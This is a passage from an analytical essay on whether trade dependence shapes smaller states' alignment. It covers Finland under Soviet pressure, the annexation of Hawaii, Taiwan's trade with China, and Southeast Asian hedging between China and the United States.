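| 1966–70 | 14.6 | 19.6 | 10.2 |

The Soviet share of Finland's trade averaged about 15 per cent over the clearing period and peaked at more than a quarter in the early to mid-1980s, according to *Finnish trade with the USSR* (Sutela, 2005). Expensive oil helps explain the peak. When the price of oil doubled, most importing countries became poorer. Under clearing, however, the Soviet Union earned twice as much in an account that it could spend only in Finland, so Finnish factories got more orders.

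Britain bought more from Finland than the Soviet Union did in every period in the table, but Finland did not defer to Britain as it did to the Soviet Union. The British Foreign Office wanted to use trade for political ends, but Jensen-Eriksen found that the Treasury and the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, consistently refused. Buying a large share of a country's exports gives a government little influence if it won't use the trade politically.

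Some Finnish industries depended on the Soviet market much more than these averages suggest. According to Ekedahl, about half of shipbuilding and engineering exports went to the Soviet Union. Wood products made up about $40 million of Finland's $140 million in exports to the Soviet Union, and in 1961 A. G. White, a Board of Trade official, thought Finland could sell these to Western buyers instead. He thought ships, engineering products and dairy goods, which made up 11 per cent of all Finnish exports, would be much harder to sell elsewhere.

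### The Night Frost crisis, 1958–59

In the July 1958 elections, the Communists' electoral alliance won more seats than any other party, but the other main parties left it out of the coalition that the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed in August. The CIA's *Soviet Pressure on Finland* (1958) called his government the most conservative and nationalist in Finland since 1945, and suggested that Soviet leaders feared it would move closer to the West.

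The Soviet Union withdrew its ambassador without the usual courtesies, stopped issuing visas to Finns and did not reply when Finland proposed trade talks for October. It also cancelled some contracts, delayed payments and told several large firms to expect no new orders. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Finland to the Department of State*, the American ambassador, John Hickerson, reported that Finnish officials worried mainly about losing trade and regarded the diplomatic snubs as a nuisance. Nearly 30,000 Finns were already out of work, and the CIA thought the number might reach 100,000 by March, in a labour force of two million.

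The existing trade agreement ran until the end of December, so most of the damage had not yet happened. Hickerson estimated in a November State Department telegram that Finland would need no more than $60–70 million in emergency aid to get through a Soviet boycott while it found Western markets. Washington let him offer farm surpluses, oil on credit and loans. Hickerson reported that Prime Minister Fagerholm thanked him for the offer but had already decided to make what he called "minor" changes to the government.

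On 4 December the Agrarian Party's ministers withdrew from the government. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crisis, the party's reason was that this government could no longer maintain good relations with the Soviet Union. Fagerholm resigned. President Urho Kekkonen, also an Agrarian, publicly called Western offers of help dangerous to Finland, "however well-meaning". An Agrarian minority government took over in January, and trade talks resumed after Kekkonen met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Leningrad. The crisis got its name from Khrushchev's remark that relations had suffered a "night frost".

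This is stronger evidence for the influence effect than any of the Balkan cases, because the Finns themselves said they feared for their trade, and a government fell within weeks. It fell before the main losses occurred, which fits Ross's observation that small states tend to give way before they test a threat. But the United States had offered to cover much of the loss. Kekkonen refused partly because accepting would have made the Soviet Union more suspicious of Finland, which was dangerous because of the Soviet army. The trade threat was therefore effective partly because of the military threat.

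Finnish politics also mattered. Kekkonen had beaten Fagerholm by only two electoral votes in the 1956 presidential election, and Hickerson heard that Kekkonen was trying to bring the government down. Johannes Virolainen, the Agrarian foreign minister who resigned, concluded decades later that Finland's deep internal division was the basic cause of the crisis, as Häikiö recounts in *Suomalaisia historiantulkintoja vuoden 1958 ns. yöpakkaskriisistä*. A more united government might have accepted the American money and waited.

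Ekedahl dates an effective Soviet veto over Finnish governments to this episode. In 1970 voters moved clearly to the right, but after the Soviet Union indicated that it did not want the coalition to change, the same parties formed the next government. The veto was a more serious loss of freedom than keeping quiet about a dispute, because it affected who could govern the country. It still did not require Finland to disarm, and Finland had no alliance to leave.

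### The Note crisis of 1961

On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union sent Finland a note calling for military consultations under the 1948 treaty, because of what it described as a threat from West Germany. Consultations could have led to Soviet troops or bases in Finland, which would have ended Finland's neutrality. The Berlin Wall had gone up that August, and Finland was preparing for a presidential election in which the Social Democrats, the Conservatives and other parties backed a former attorney-general, Olavi Honka, against Kekkonen.

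American and British diplomats had spent months preparing for another economic attack. The State Department estimated that Finland might need $100–150 million in credits if its Soviet trade stopped. British officials decided that Britain could not afford to contribute, and one warned that Finland might become "a semi-permanent pensioner" of the West. He also saw that if Finland sold more in the West, its exports would compete with British ones.

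The economic attack never came. President Kennedy sent Kekkonen a personal letter offering economic and political help, but Kekkonen declined the economic aid because he did not expect economic pressure. In late November he flew to Novosibirsk, in Siberia, to negotiate with Khrushchev. While he was there, Honka gave up his candidacy and Khrushchev agreed to postpone the consultations.

Historians disagree about what the Soviet Union wanted from the 1961 crisis. Some see a real security crisis connected with Berlin, while others think the main purpose was to keep Kekkonen in office. Hannu Rautkallio argues that Kekkonen and the Soviet Communist Party staged the crisis together. On any of these accounts, the Soviet Union got a Finnish politician to step aside without threatening trade. Trade, which it had used for a similar purpose in 1958, was therefore a convenient means of pressure but not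 a necessary one. Trade pressure might also have worked less well in 1961, when only 1.4 per cent of the Finnish workforce was unemployed.

### The army and the agreement with the European Economic Community

Finland kept its own forces. The 1947 peace treaty limited its army to 34,400 men and its air force to 60 aircraft, but conscription gave the country a much larger trained reserve. It bought roughly a third of its military equipment from the Soviet Union and a third from the West, and made the rest itself. This was an ambiguous form of internal balancing, because the troops' official task was to keep others from attacking the Soviet Union through Finland, but they would also have had to fight a Soviet invasion.

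Soviet reactions limited this policy too. After the Note crisis the United States made $10 million available so that Finland could buy American military equipment cheaply. Kekkonen agreed at first, then changed his mind because of the Cuban missile crisis.

Finland hedged in its trade policy. High tariffs in western Europe would have put its paper exports at a disadvantage, because competitors such as Sweden were gaining free access. In 1961 Finland made an agreement with the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which included Britain and Sweden. Kekkonen first obtained Khrushchev's consent by promising Soviet goods the same tariff cuts. By Ekedahl's figures, the share of Finnish exports going to EFTA countries rose from 34 to 43 per cent between 1960 and 1970.

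A free trade agreement with the European Economic Community (EEC) was harder to get past Moscow. Before Finland signed it in the autumn of 1973, it made a series of concessions:

- It renewed the 1948 treaty in 1970, five years early.
- It bought Soviet locomotives, although building them at home made more economic sense, and a Soviet nuclear power plant, although other bids were lower. It also agreed to buy natural gas and a second plant.
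- It signed a cooperation agreement with the Soviet-led economic bloc in May 1973 and began talks on removing trade barriers with five eastern European states.

Finland refused to include a clause in its trade agreement with the EEC about developing cooperation beyond trade, according to Paavonen's *From national protection to global market economy* (2015). It also kept the right to restrict oil imports, which protected the Soviet share. Parliament approved the agreement by 141 votes to 36, according to Finland 100's *Important dates*.

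Finland had given way completely on Nordec, a proposed customs union with Sweden, Norway and Denmark. In March 1970 it announced that it would not sign the treaty, after Soviet leaders told Kekkonen that Finland could not join. In one message, sent through the Finnish Communists, Moscow hinted that it might re-examine the pattern of trade between the two countries. Ekedahl thought that Finland could do without Nordec, while Finnish leaders considered the EEC agreement vital. This fits Wagner's argument, since Finland conceded where it had little to lose and bargained for years to avoid losing the EEC agreement.

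### The collapse of Soviet trade and the turn to the West

In December 1990 the Soviet Union withdrew from the clearing agreement. Finland's established exporters had lobbied to keep clearing for at least two or three more years, and the Finnish government had tried to arrange this. Finnish exports to the Soviet Union then collapsed, and Finland went into a depression in which output fell by 14 per cent.

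Finland's output fell by about 6 per cent in 1991. In two official Finnish models cited by Sutela (2006) in *Finnish Trade with the USSR*, lost exports to the Soviet Union accounted for 2–3 percentage points of that fall, or between a third and a half. *Can large trade shocks cause crises?* (Gulan, Haavio and Kilponen, 2021) also found a significant effect, but one too small to cause a full crisis by itself, and gave a major role to shocks that began inside Finland. The economists Yuriy Gorodnichenko, Enrique Mendoza and Linda Tesar attribute more of the depression to the loss of Soviet trade.

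These estimates show roughly what a complete stoppage of trade would have cost Finland during the Cold War, although the Soviet share of exports had fallen well below its peak by 1990. Losing 2–3 per cent of output in one year is painful, and shipyard towns would have suffered far more than the average, but countries lose much more in a war. A Finnish government that feared only the loss of trade could probably have survived that loss with Western loans.

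Finland applied to join the European Community in March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union broke up, and joined the European Union in 1995. Paavonen sees the application as a reaction to the upheaval in the Soviet Union and Russia. The 1948 treaty had lapsed in January 1992, and that May Finland chose American fighter aircraft to replace its Soviet and Swedish ones.

Finland did not apply to join NATO until May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and became a member in April 2023. Trade had not been much of an obstacle for some time. Russia took only about 4 per cent of Finnish exports in 2020, according to BOFIT's *Finnish trade with Russia collapsed last year* (2021). Finland stayed out of the alliance for three decades after its Soviet trade collapsed, and joined when it saw a greater military danger. This does not prove that trade had no influence during the Cold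 War, because a weakened Russia gave Finland less reason to seek allies against it in the 1990s.

### Constraint, reward or irrelevance

The events of 1958 and the Soviet message about Nordec suggest that trade constrained Finland, but Finnish deference did not follow the Soviet share of its exports. By Ekedahl's figures, that share fell from about 18 per cent in 1960 to about 12 per cent in the early 1970s, and she judged that the threat of economic reprisals had weakened. Yet in 1970 Finland gave up Nordec and kept a coalition that the voters had turned against.

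Finland's long border with the Soviet Union explains more of its policy than trade does. Ekedahl considered Finland's military helplessness the most important influence on that policy. Fear of the Soviet army can explain the 1948 treaty, the outcome of the Note crisis and Finland's refusal of Western aid, even if trade had little influence on them. It does not explain why the Soviet Union used trade to put pressure on Finland in 1958. Holding up contracts was presumably safer than threatening an invasion, and easier to reverse. Trade therefore let the Soviet Union interfere in matters that were hardly worth a military crisis, such as the make-up of a coalition.

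Many Finns remember the trade as a reward. It gave them a steady market for manufactured goods, and Finland kept its democracy and grew rich. Wagner's argument implies that if the trade was a payment for restraint, the Soviet terms should have been generous. Sutela reports good reasons to think the clearing arrangement with Finland was a bad deal for the Soviet Union, which could have sold its oil for convertible currency and bought from anyone. That would fit a Soviet policy of paying Finland to stay friendly. However, the evidence that Finnish exporters earned unusually high profits is fragmentary, and Finland seems to have paid roughly average prices for Soviet oil in the 1960s.

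## Business groups that profit from the trade: Hawaii and Taiwan

Trade with a stronger state can affect a weaker state's policy even when the stronger state makes no threat. The trade enriches some people, who gain political weight through their money and the jobs they provide, and they press for policies that protect it. In 1990 Finland's exporters lobbied to keep the clearing system with the Soviet Union because it brought them orders, although the Soviet Union wasn't threatening to stop the trade to get something from Finland. Importers can do this too, as German industry did over Russian gas. If these groups succeed, the government may come to see friendship with the stronger state as in the national interest.

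Hirschman wrote that vested interests could become a "commercial fifth column". The political scientists Rawi Abdelal and Jonathan Kirshner made a version of this argument in 1999. As Ross summarises it, corporate interests influence security policy until the state "redefines" its national interest and changes its alignment. The state then no longer wants to balance against the stronger one, though it might still want to if it only feared a stoppage of trade.

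It is hard to prove that exporters persuaded a government, because a government that never felt threatened would act in much the same way. Ross also objects that Abdelal and Kirshner tested the idea on Russia's smaller neighbours after the Cold War, when Russia was militarily superior to them, so its military power could also explain their behaviour. Better evidence would be a case in which exporters changed their political position when their profits changed, and the government then followed them.

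Papayoanou expects pressure of this kind to slow balancing by democratic great powers. One of his examples is Britain before 1914, when British banks and merchants did a lot of business with Germany and the government avoided a binding promise to fight alongside France. Britain still declared war in August 1914, so commerce at most delayed its commitment. Many Liberal politicians also disliked continental alliances on principle, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to trade.

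### Sugar and the Hawaiian kingdom

Hawaii was an independent kingdom when it signed the *Treaty of Reciprocity* with the United States in 1875. From September 1876, Hawaiian sugar entered the United States duty-free. In return, Hawaii admitted American goods duty-free and promised not to give other countries similar privileges or lease them its ports, according to University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *December 6, 1885*. Even before the sugar boom began, these promises made it harder for Hawaii to seek help from Britain, the most obvious counterweight to the United States.

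Econlib's *Hawaii*, a 1915 book chapter by the economist Frank Taussig, explains who gained from the treaty. The United States still charged a duty of two cents a pound on most other foreign sugar, which kept the American price high. Hawaiian planters sold at that price without paying the duty, so the treaty was in effect a subsidy of two cents a pound. Sugar exports to the United States rose from 21 million pounds in 1876 to 114 million in 1883 and 224.5 million in 1890, according to La Croix and Grandy's figures, reproduced by Somerville. At the 1890 volume, the subsidy was worth about $4.5 million a year, or roughly $50 for every person in the islands.

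Most of this money went to a small group of planters, mostly Americans or people of American descent, who controlled the best land. Hawaii even imported grain and meat it could have produced itself, because growing sugar was more profitable. By 1890 it sent 99 per cent of its exports to the United States and bought 76 per cent of its imports there, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Annexation of Hawaii*. No Balkan state depended on Germany that heavily in 1938.

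La Croix and Grandy (1997), in *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade and the Overthrow of the Hawaiian Kingdom*, argue that the normal working of the treaty gradually weakened Hawaii's bargaining position. Either side could end the treaty after seven years, but Hawaii's mills and irrigation works were of little use without the American market. When the two governments negotiated an extension, the US Senate added an article giving the United States exclusive use of Pearl Harbor as a naval station.

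King Kalākaua at first resisted the Pearl Harbor article. In July 1887 armed white residents forced him to accept a constitution that removed most of his powers and set property requirements that kept most native Hawaiians from voting for the upper house. He accepted the article later that year. Castle (1999), in *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894*, attributes his acceptance to pressure from sugar interests.

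The planters lost their advantage when the McKinley Tariff of 1890 let all foreign sugar into the United States duty-free and paid American growers a subsidy of two cents a pound, which Hawaiian growers did not get. Taussig reports that the price in Hawaii was said to have fallen from $100 to $60 a ton in a single day. That is a drop of two cents a pound, for a ton of 2,000 pounds. According to Castle, by the summer of 1892 sugar was selling for less than it cost to produce, and land values and bank deposits had fallen.

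La Croix and Grandy describe the American tariff as opportunistic, but Castle found that Hawaii hardly figured in the debate over it. William McKinley, the congressman behind the bill, had promised western voters cheap sugar, and Secretary of State James Blaine wanted a bargaining tool for trade with Latin America. Castle's account seems convincing, but the planters' losses were the same whatever the Americans' motives. He reports that many planters and businessmen who had opposed joining the United States now supported it, because annexation would entitle them to the subsidy. They changed their position when their profits changed, as one would expect from Abdelal and Kirshner's argument.

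In 1891 Blaine offered to pay Hawaiian growers the same subsidy. In return he wanted Pearl Harbor permanently, the right to land troops to restore order, and a promise that Hawaii would not make a treaty with another power without first informing Washington. Queen Liliʻuokalani, who succeeded Kalākaua that year, rejected all of it. Wagner describes this kind of bargain, in which a strong state offers better terms of trade in exchange for a political concession. The queen seems to have valued Hawaii's independence more than income that went mostly to other people.

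In January 1893 Queen Liliuokalani tried to introduce a constitution that would restore some of the monarchy's powers. A committee of mostly American and European residents overthrew her within days, while American marines and sailors were ashore in Honolulu. The new government immediately asked the United States to annex the islands.

### How far planters' interests explain the annexation

Taussig considered sugar the root of the movement for annexation, although he thought it unfair to call it the only motive. The planters were divided over annexation. They relied on Chinese and other labourers bound by contracts lasting several years, and American law would forbid both the contracts and further Chinese immigration. Claus Spreckels, the richest man in the sugar business, opposed annexation. The revolution's leaders said they had acted because the queen tried to change the constitution.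 They had an obvious reason to play down sugar, but her attempt does explain why the revolution came in January 1893, when sugar prices had already been low for almost two years.

Planters' interests also do not explain why annexation took five more years. President Grover Cleveland withdrew the annexation treaty from the Senate in March 1893. In 1894 Congress put a duty back on foreign sugar, which restored the planters' profits. The planters still had reason to want annexation, because either country could now end the 1875 treaty with a year's notice. But the United States did not annex Hawaii until 1898, under a new president and during a war with Spain that made a Pacific base more valuable.

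Many native Hawaiians never accepted the change. In October 1897 a group of residents, most of them native Hawaiians, sent Washington a memorial about it, reproduced in Teaching American History's *The Annexation of Hawaii*. They said they had been qualified to vote before the overthrow. The republic that replaced the monarchy had restricted voting further.

Hawaii is therefore strong evidence that trade can make a group rich enough to take over a small state, but weaker evidence that trade changes how a country sees its own interests, because many of the people who got rich were already American. The landing of American forces also raises Ross's problem again, since Hawaii's main customer was also the dominant military power.

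### Taiwan's trade with a state that claims it

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and has tried to use trade to bring it closer. Paik (2023), in *Tackling Cross-Strait Paradox*, notes that Chinese leaders were open about their political aims. In 1988 China issued rules to encourage Taiwanese investment. It later set up two special investment zones across the strait in Fujian and accepted a large trade deficit with Taiwan. Taiwanese firms looking for cheaper labour moved in quickly.

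China's share of Taiwan's total trade rose from 1.5 per cent in 1986 to 9.2 per cent in 1993 and 18.7 per cent in 2004. Taiwan's annual approved investment in China grew from $962 million in 1994 to $6.9 billion in 2004. As Taiwan became a democracy, business owners also gained political influence because they could now fund candidates or stand for office. These changes should have made Taiwan's policy towards China steadily friendlier.

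It did so only until about 1993. Taiwan legalised some trade and travel, and the two sides opened semi-official talks. But President Lee Teng-hui visited the United States in 1995 against China's wishes, and China responded with missile exercises near the island. In 1999 Lee described relations with China as relations between states, and in 2002 his successor, Chen Shui-bian, spoke of "one country on each side". Taiwan's trade with China nearly quadrupled between 1994 and 2004.

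Paik attributes this to what he calls a domestic split, a peaceful conflict between hostile groups of similar strength. Families who had lived in Taiwan before 1945 had long resented the Kuomintang (KMT), the party that had fled there from the mainland and ruled as a dictatorship. Once these families could vote freely, politicians gained more by appealing to Taiwanese identity than by protecting business with China. Paik thinks the conflict had eased by 2005 and that economic interests then counted for more. The KMT's Ma Ying-jeou won the presidency in 2008 after promising better relations with China.

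The dates do not fit perfectly, since Chen remained president until May 2008 and his government held a referendum that March on joining the United Nations under the name Taiwan. But Paik's case also counts against a purely military explanation. China was becoming much stronger than Taiwan throughout these years, so if Taiwan had simply been giving in to power, it should have grown more cautious after 1994 as well.

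Ma's presidency, from 2008 to 2016, fits the business explanation best. Taiwan expanded its trade with China, and its defence spending fell as a share of the economy. By Ross's figures, exports to China and Hong Kong were worth between a quarter and a third of Taiwan's GDP in 2014. Ross notes that China had deployed as many as 750 missiles opposite Taiwan by 2005, so fear could also explain the policy. Closer trade also produced opposition. In March 2014 students occupied Taiwan's parliament to stop a services trade agreement with China, which never took effect.

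Taiwan then turned towards Washington. In 2016 and again in 2020, voters elected Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which grew out of the opposition to KMT rule. Her government bought 66 American fighter aircraft and extended compulsory military service from four months to a year. Her successor, Lai Ching-te, planned to spend more than 3 per cent of GDP on defence in 2026, although by a broader definition than before. Taiwan made this turn while it depended more than ever on the Chinese market. China and Hong Kong took a record 43.9 per cent of its exports in 2020, according to Taipei Times (2025).

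Focus Taiwan reports that the Chinese share of Taiwan's exports fell to 31.7 per cent in 2024 and 26.6 per cent in 2025, when the United States took 30.9 per cent and became Taiwan's largest export market for the first time in 26 years. The Chinese share was about 25 per cent in July 2026, based on sales in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's exports could top US$850 billion in 2026* (2026) and the total in Trading Economics' *Taiwan Exports Rise Less Than Expected* (2026). Exports to China and Hong Kong still grew by 13 per cent in 2025, but their share fell because sales elsewhere, especially of AI equipment, grew much faster. Taiwan's exporters still have a great deal to lose in China, but many now earn more from American customers.

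### What businesspeople with interests in China did

China has pressured individual firms as well as courted them. In March 2005 Hsu Wen-long, a manufacturer who had supported Chen and had factories in China, published a letter saying that Taiwan and the mainland belonged to one China. In 2021 Chinese authorities fined the Far Eastern Group, a Taiwanese conglomerate, and warned that supporters of independence could not make money on the mainland. Its chairman soon wrote that he opposed independence. Both men had reason to fear for their businesses, so their statements are poor evidence of what they believed or how they voted. Three essays in the Wilson Center's *Cross-Strait Economic Ties* had described it as unlikely that Beijing would use Taiwan's economic dependence to coerce it politically.

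Election results are also hard to interpret. Before the 2012 vote, several prominent business leaders endorsed Ma's position on China, and by press estimates about 200,000 Taiwanese living on the mainland flew home to vote. Ma won by almost 800,000 votes, so the returning voters could not have decided the result on their own. The endorsements may have swayed other voters, but Ma's supporters had many reasons to vote for him. Paik's evidence is about government policy, so it doesn't show whether people with business in China vote differently from otherwise similar people without it. Testing that would require accounting for party loyalty and family origin, since those also influence who invests in China.

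Business seems to have influenced Taiwan's economic rules. In the 1990s Lee banned investments in China of more than $50 million. Paik finds that Chen, though he favoured independence more strongly, was more reluctant to impose such limits because his party was short of money and had to consider its business supporters. They did not stop him from antagonising China in other ways.

Fu (2026), in *Hirschmanesque Effects*, uses a similar case, Junichiro Koizumi's government in Japan, to study when trade with China produces political influence. Koizumi had been visiting Yasukuni, a shrine whose honoured war dead include convicted war criminals. In May 2006 a leading Japanese business association urged him to stop because the visits damaged relations with China, but he went again that August.

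### Whether lobbies make policy or follow it

A lobby that supports friendly relations may exist only because a government chose friendly relations earlier. Hawaii's great sugar fortunes came after the 1875 treaty, which the United States made largely because it feared that Britain would acquire the islands. Taiwan began easing restrictions on contact and trade with China in 1986, when China accounted for less than 2 per cent of Taiwan's trade. The friendlier policy that Paik observes up to 1993 could therefore have caused much of the growth in trade, rather than resulted from it.

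However, a lobby created by a policy can still defend that policy against a later government. This happened in Hawaii, where people who had profited from the treaty helped remove a queen who would not accept the American terms for restoring their profits. In Taiwan, Lee and Chen defied China even though thousands of firms had money invested there, and business groups neither removed them nor changed their foreign policy.

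The gains from trade were more concentrated in Hawaii than in Taiwan, because one crop supported Hawaii's economy and a few families controlled it. Taiwan's exporters sold many products to several large markets, so their interests differed from one another. But Hawaii also had a rival group with a strong national identity, the native Hawaiians, who were still the largest ethnic group in 1890. The constitution of 1887 had taken away much of their political power, and they had no army that could resist the American forces. In Taiwan, people who put national identity ahead of trade could vote out a government they thought too close to China, as they did in 2016.

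## Southeast Asian states between China and the United States

Taiwan's exporters have been shifting from the Chinese market to the American one, but most Southeast Asian countries depend on both China and the United States, because their factories buy parts from China and sell many of the finished goods to Americans. China is also far stronger than any of these countries and disputes parts of the South China Sea with several of them.

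### Trade, investment and security ties

In 2024 China accounted for 19.7 per cent of the trade of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the United States for 11.5 per cent, according to Voronoi's *ASEAN Trade More Heavily Tied to China than the U.S. in 2024*. Each bought 15.3 per cent of the region's exports, so China had no more leverage as a buyer than the United States did. The difference came entirely from imports, of which China supplied 24.2 per cent and the United States 7.6 per cent.

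Southeast Asia's trade with both countries has grown since. China's trade with ASEAN rose by 7.4 per cent in 2025 to $1.05 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China-ASEAN trade exceeds $1t for first time in 2025* (2026). American imports from ASEAN rose by 28.9 per cent to $453.7 billion, according to USTR's *Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)*, so the United States was probably buying more from ASEAN than China was by the end of that year.

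American firms also invest more in Southeast Asia than Chinese firms do. In 2023 they provided roughly a third of the foreign direct investment entering the region, much of it in Singapore, while firms from mainland China provided less than a tenth. But Liu (2025), in *ASEAN-China corridor*, credits Chinese money with raising investment in Vietnam, Malaysia and Thailand in 2025.

Only the Philippines and Thailand are formal American allies, the Philippines through a 1951 defence treaty and Thailand through a 1954 pact. Several other states have informal arrangements, which the political scientist Evelyn Goh describes in The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers*. Singapore hosts an American naval logistics command and has a base that can take aircraft carriers. Malaysia offers port calls, ship repairs and jungle training, Indonesia hosts naval visits and buys American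 aircraft, and Brunei joins naval exercises. Vietnam holds regular defence talks with Washington. Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste have more limited ties, and Myanmar has had almost none since its army seized power in 2021.

### What hedging means and how to test for it

Scholars of the region usually call this behaviour hedging. Kuik (2024), in *Explaining Hedging*, expects a state to hedge when it is unsure both who threatens it and who would protect it. A state that is sure of both will balance against the threat. One that sees a clear threat but has no reliable protector will give in, and one that has a reliable patron and no serious threat will side with that patron for profit. Domestic politics determines how a state hedges. Leaders who justify their rule by economic growth, for example, tend to play down security risks that would be costly to address.

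Goh uses the word more narrowly, for states that leave their alignment ambiguous, so by her definition a treaty ally can't really hedge.

Critics object that almost any policy fits the usual definitions of hedging. Chang, in *Not between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, cites studies that together classify nearly every Asia-Pacific state as hedging, even Japan and Cambodia, and concludes that the idea cannot be proved wrong. Jones and Jenne (2021), in *Hedging and grand strategy in Southeast Asian foreign policy*, call hedging a residual category and think the term implies more strategy than governments have. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, add that if hedging can include balancing, a state that openly resists China militarily still counts as a hedger as long as it trades with China. Such a definition cannot be used to test whether trade changes defence policy,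 because it treats the trade itself as part of the hedge.

A better test leaves trade out. Haacke proposed three signs of hedging, which Chang adapts: whether a government sees a present threat or only a possible risk, what its armed forces are preparing for, and whether it leaves unclear which side it would take. Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing hedging*, would also exclude anything that costs a state nothing, such as friendly words to both powers. These ideas sharpen the usual definitions into a workable test:

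- Arming or seeking allies counts as balancing only if it is aimed at a particular power.
- Supporting a power on security matters counts as bandwagoning only if the state also gives up other protection against it.
- A state is hedging if it could still side with either power and turns down useful military cooperation to keep that choice.

Weapons and basing agreements are better evidence than official statements, which are the weakest kind because a small country near China has good reason not to call it a threat.

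### The Philippines: three presidents and three policies

In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, a reef west of Luzon, and Chinese government ships blocked it. The stand-off lasted about two months, and China has controlled the shoal ever since. In May Chinese inspectors held up Philippine bananas, saying they had found pests, and fruit rotted in Chinese ports. The inspectors had first complained of pests in March, before the stand-off, so the delays may have been partly ordinary quarantine work, but many people in Manila took them as punishment.

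If China meant this as punishment, it was much milder than China's later pressure on South Korea and Australia, and it failed. Banana growers suffered, but their sales to China made up well under 1 per cent of Philippine exports. President Benigno Aquino's government clearly balanced against China. It took China to international arbitration in January 2013, ordered a dozen South Korean light fighters, and agreed in 2014 to let large American forces rotate through Philippine bases.

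Rodrigo Duterte, who became president in June 2016, reversed the policy. The arbitrators ruled largely for the Philippines that July, but he put the ruling aside. In October he announced his "separation" from the United States during a visit to Beijing. He secured promises of about $24 billion in Chinese loans and investment, and China readmitted bananas from exporters it had banned. China was now offering gains instead of threatening losses, which is the kind of bargain Wagner describes. Money was not Duterte's only motive, since he also resented American criticism of the killings in his campaign against drugs.

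Rodrigo Duterte never ended the Philippines' 1951 defense treaty with the United States. In 2020 he gave notice that he would cancel the agreement covering visits by American troops, but he restored it in July 2021. By then much of the money expected from China had not arrived, and Chinese ships were still crowding Philippine waters. China had gained several years of near silence from the Philippine government about the South China Sea dispute, but it had not broken the alliance.

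Ferdinand Marcos Jr., president since June 2022, returned to balancing against China despite his country's heavy trade with it. In February 2023 he gave American forces access to four more bases, bringing the total to nine. Three of the new bases are in northern Luzon, the part of the country nearest Taiwan. China accounted for 21.1 per cent of Philippine trade in 2024, about twice the American share.

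Korolev (2025), in *When Hedging Fails*, compares the Philippines with Vietnam, Malaysia and two post-Soviet states. He attributes failed hedging to changes in three main variables: how uncertain the international situation is, what protection a state can find, and how prudent its leaders are. Trade is not one of them, and the Philippine record suggests that he was right to include leaders' prudence.

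### Vietnam: Chinese parts and Russian submarines

Vietnam fought a border war with China in 1979, and the two still dispute islands. Vietnam is also the ASEAN economy most exposed to Chinese trade, which in 2024 equalled 36.5 per cent of its GDP, against 23.7 per cent for trade with the United States, according to Voronoi. Most of the Chinese trade consists of imports, including the cloth and electronic parts that Vietnamese factories turn into exports. If that trade stopped, the factories would lose a supplier and, without the parts, sales to Americans as well, whereas Bulgaria's tobacco growers feared losing a buyer.

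Yet Vietnam rearmed, buying six Russian submarines and raising its military spending by 128 per cent after inflation between 2005 and 2014, the largest increase among the countries Goh compares. In May 2014 China placed an oil rig in waters where Vietnam claims the right to drill. Vietnam responded by joining an American-led programme against weapons trafficking, and two months later it sent a senior Communist Party figure known as friendly to China to Washington. Meanwhile the Chinese and Vietnamese parties and armies kept talking, and the two governments eventually calmed the dispute.

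Vietnam is building up its own strength against China while avoiding siding with either power. It refuses to join any alliance or host foreign bases, and Goh wrote in 2016 that it allowed American warships only one port visit a year. In September 2023 it raised its ties with the United States to its highest diplomatic rank, which China already held, and three months later it signed dozens of agreements with China.

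Vietnam's case fits poorly with Kuik's theory, which predicts that a state facing a clear threat without a reliable protector will give in. One could reply that Vietnam's leaders were never certain China was a threat, since the two ruling parties are close, but that would require separate evidence of what the leaders believed.

Goh's explanation for why Vietnam has not allied with the United States has little to do with trade. Older Vietnamese leaders suspect that the United States wants to end communist rule, and they don't want to depend on a distant power while China remains next door.

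### Cambodia: similar trade, opposite alignment

Cambodia's trade looks much like Vietnam's. In 2024 its trade with China equalled 32.2 per cent of GDP and its trade with the United States 21.6 per cent. Almost nine tenths of its trade with China was imports. The United States is Cambodia's largest customer and buys more than a third of its exports, many of them clothes sewn from Chinese cloth.

But Cambodia has come much closer to bandwagoning with China than to hedging. When it chaired ASEAN in July 2012, it would not let the foreign ministers' joint statement mention Scarborough Shoal, and for the first time in 45 years they issued no statement. China paid for the expansion of Cambodia's naval base at Ream, where Chinese warships began making long stays in late 2023. Cambodia denies that China has a base there.

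Cambodia's apparent bandwagoning with China is partly an attempt to balance against its neighbours, Thailand and Vietnam. Goh notes that Cambodia and Laos welcome China as a counterweight to both countries. Vietnamese troops occupied Cambodia for a decade from 1979, and Thai and Cambodian forces fought along their border in 2025. Cambodia has no claims in the South China Sea, so it sees Thailand and Vietnam as more dangerous than China.

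Hun Sen, who was prime minister until his son succeeded him in 2023, also wanted support that didn't depend on how he treated his opponents. After Cambodia's supreme court dissolved the main opposition party in 2017, the European Union withdrew some of the country's trade preferences. China kept lending, and it holds more than a third of Cambodia's public foreign debt. China's influence there comes more from credit and political protection than from trade.

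Vietnam and Cambodia rely on China and the United States for the same kinds of trade, to a similar degree, yet Vietnam has armed against China while Cambodia has given the Chinese navy access. The comparison is useful, though two cases can't settle the matter.

### American tariffs and the 2026 survey

In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs of up to 49 per cent on Southeast Asian goods, with the highest rate for Cambodia. By August it had settled on 19 or 20 per cent for most of the larger exporters. Despite its alliance with the United States, the Philippines got 19 per cent, the same rate as Cambodia.

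American tariffs did not shrink Southeast Asia's trade. By December the effective tariff rate was about 11 per cent for many ASEAN members and 31 per cent for China, according to Bloomberg's *Southeast Asia Emerges as Surprise Winner in US-China Trade Spat* (2025). The region came to rely more on both powers. Its goods replaced Chinese ones in American shops, and the Lowy Institute found that Chinese parts, machinery and investment had mostly helped it grow.

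The United States also used its position as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump told Thailand and Cambodia that he would make no trade deal with either while they were fighting. They agreed to a ceasefire within days, though fighting resumed in December. In October Cambodia signed a trade agreement with the United States, which soon lifted its arms embargo on Cambodia. China's closest partner in the region thus moved somewhat towards the United States, its main customer, as Hirschman would have expected, although Cambodia also wanted American help against Thailand.

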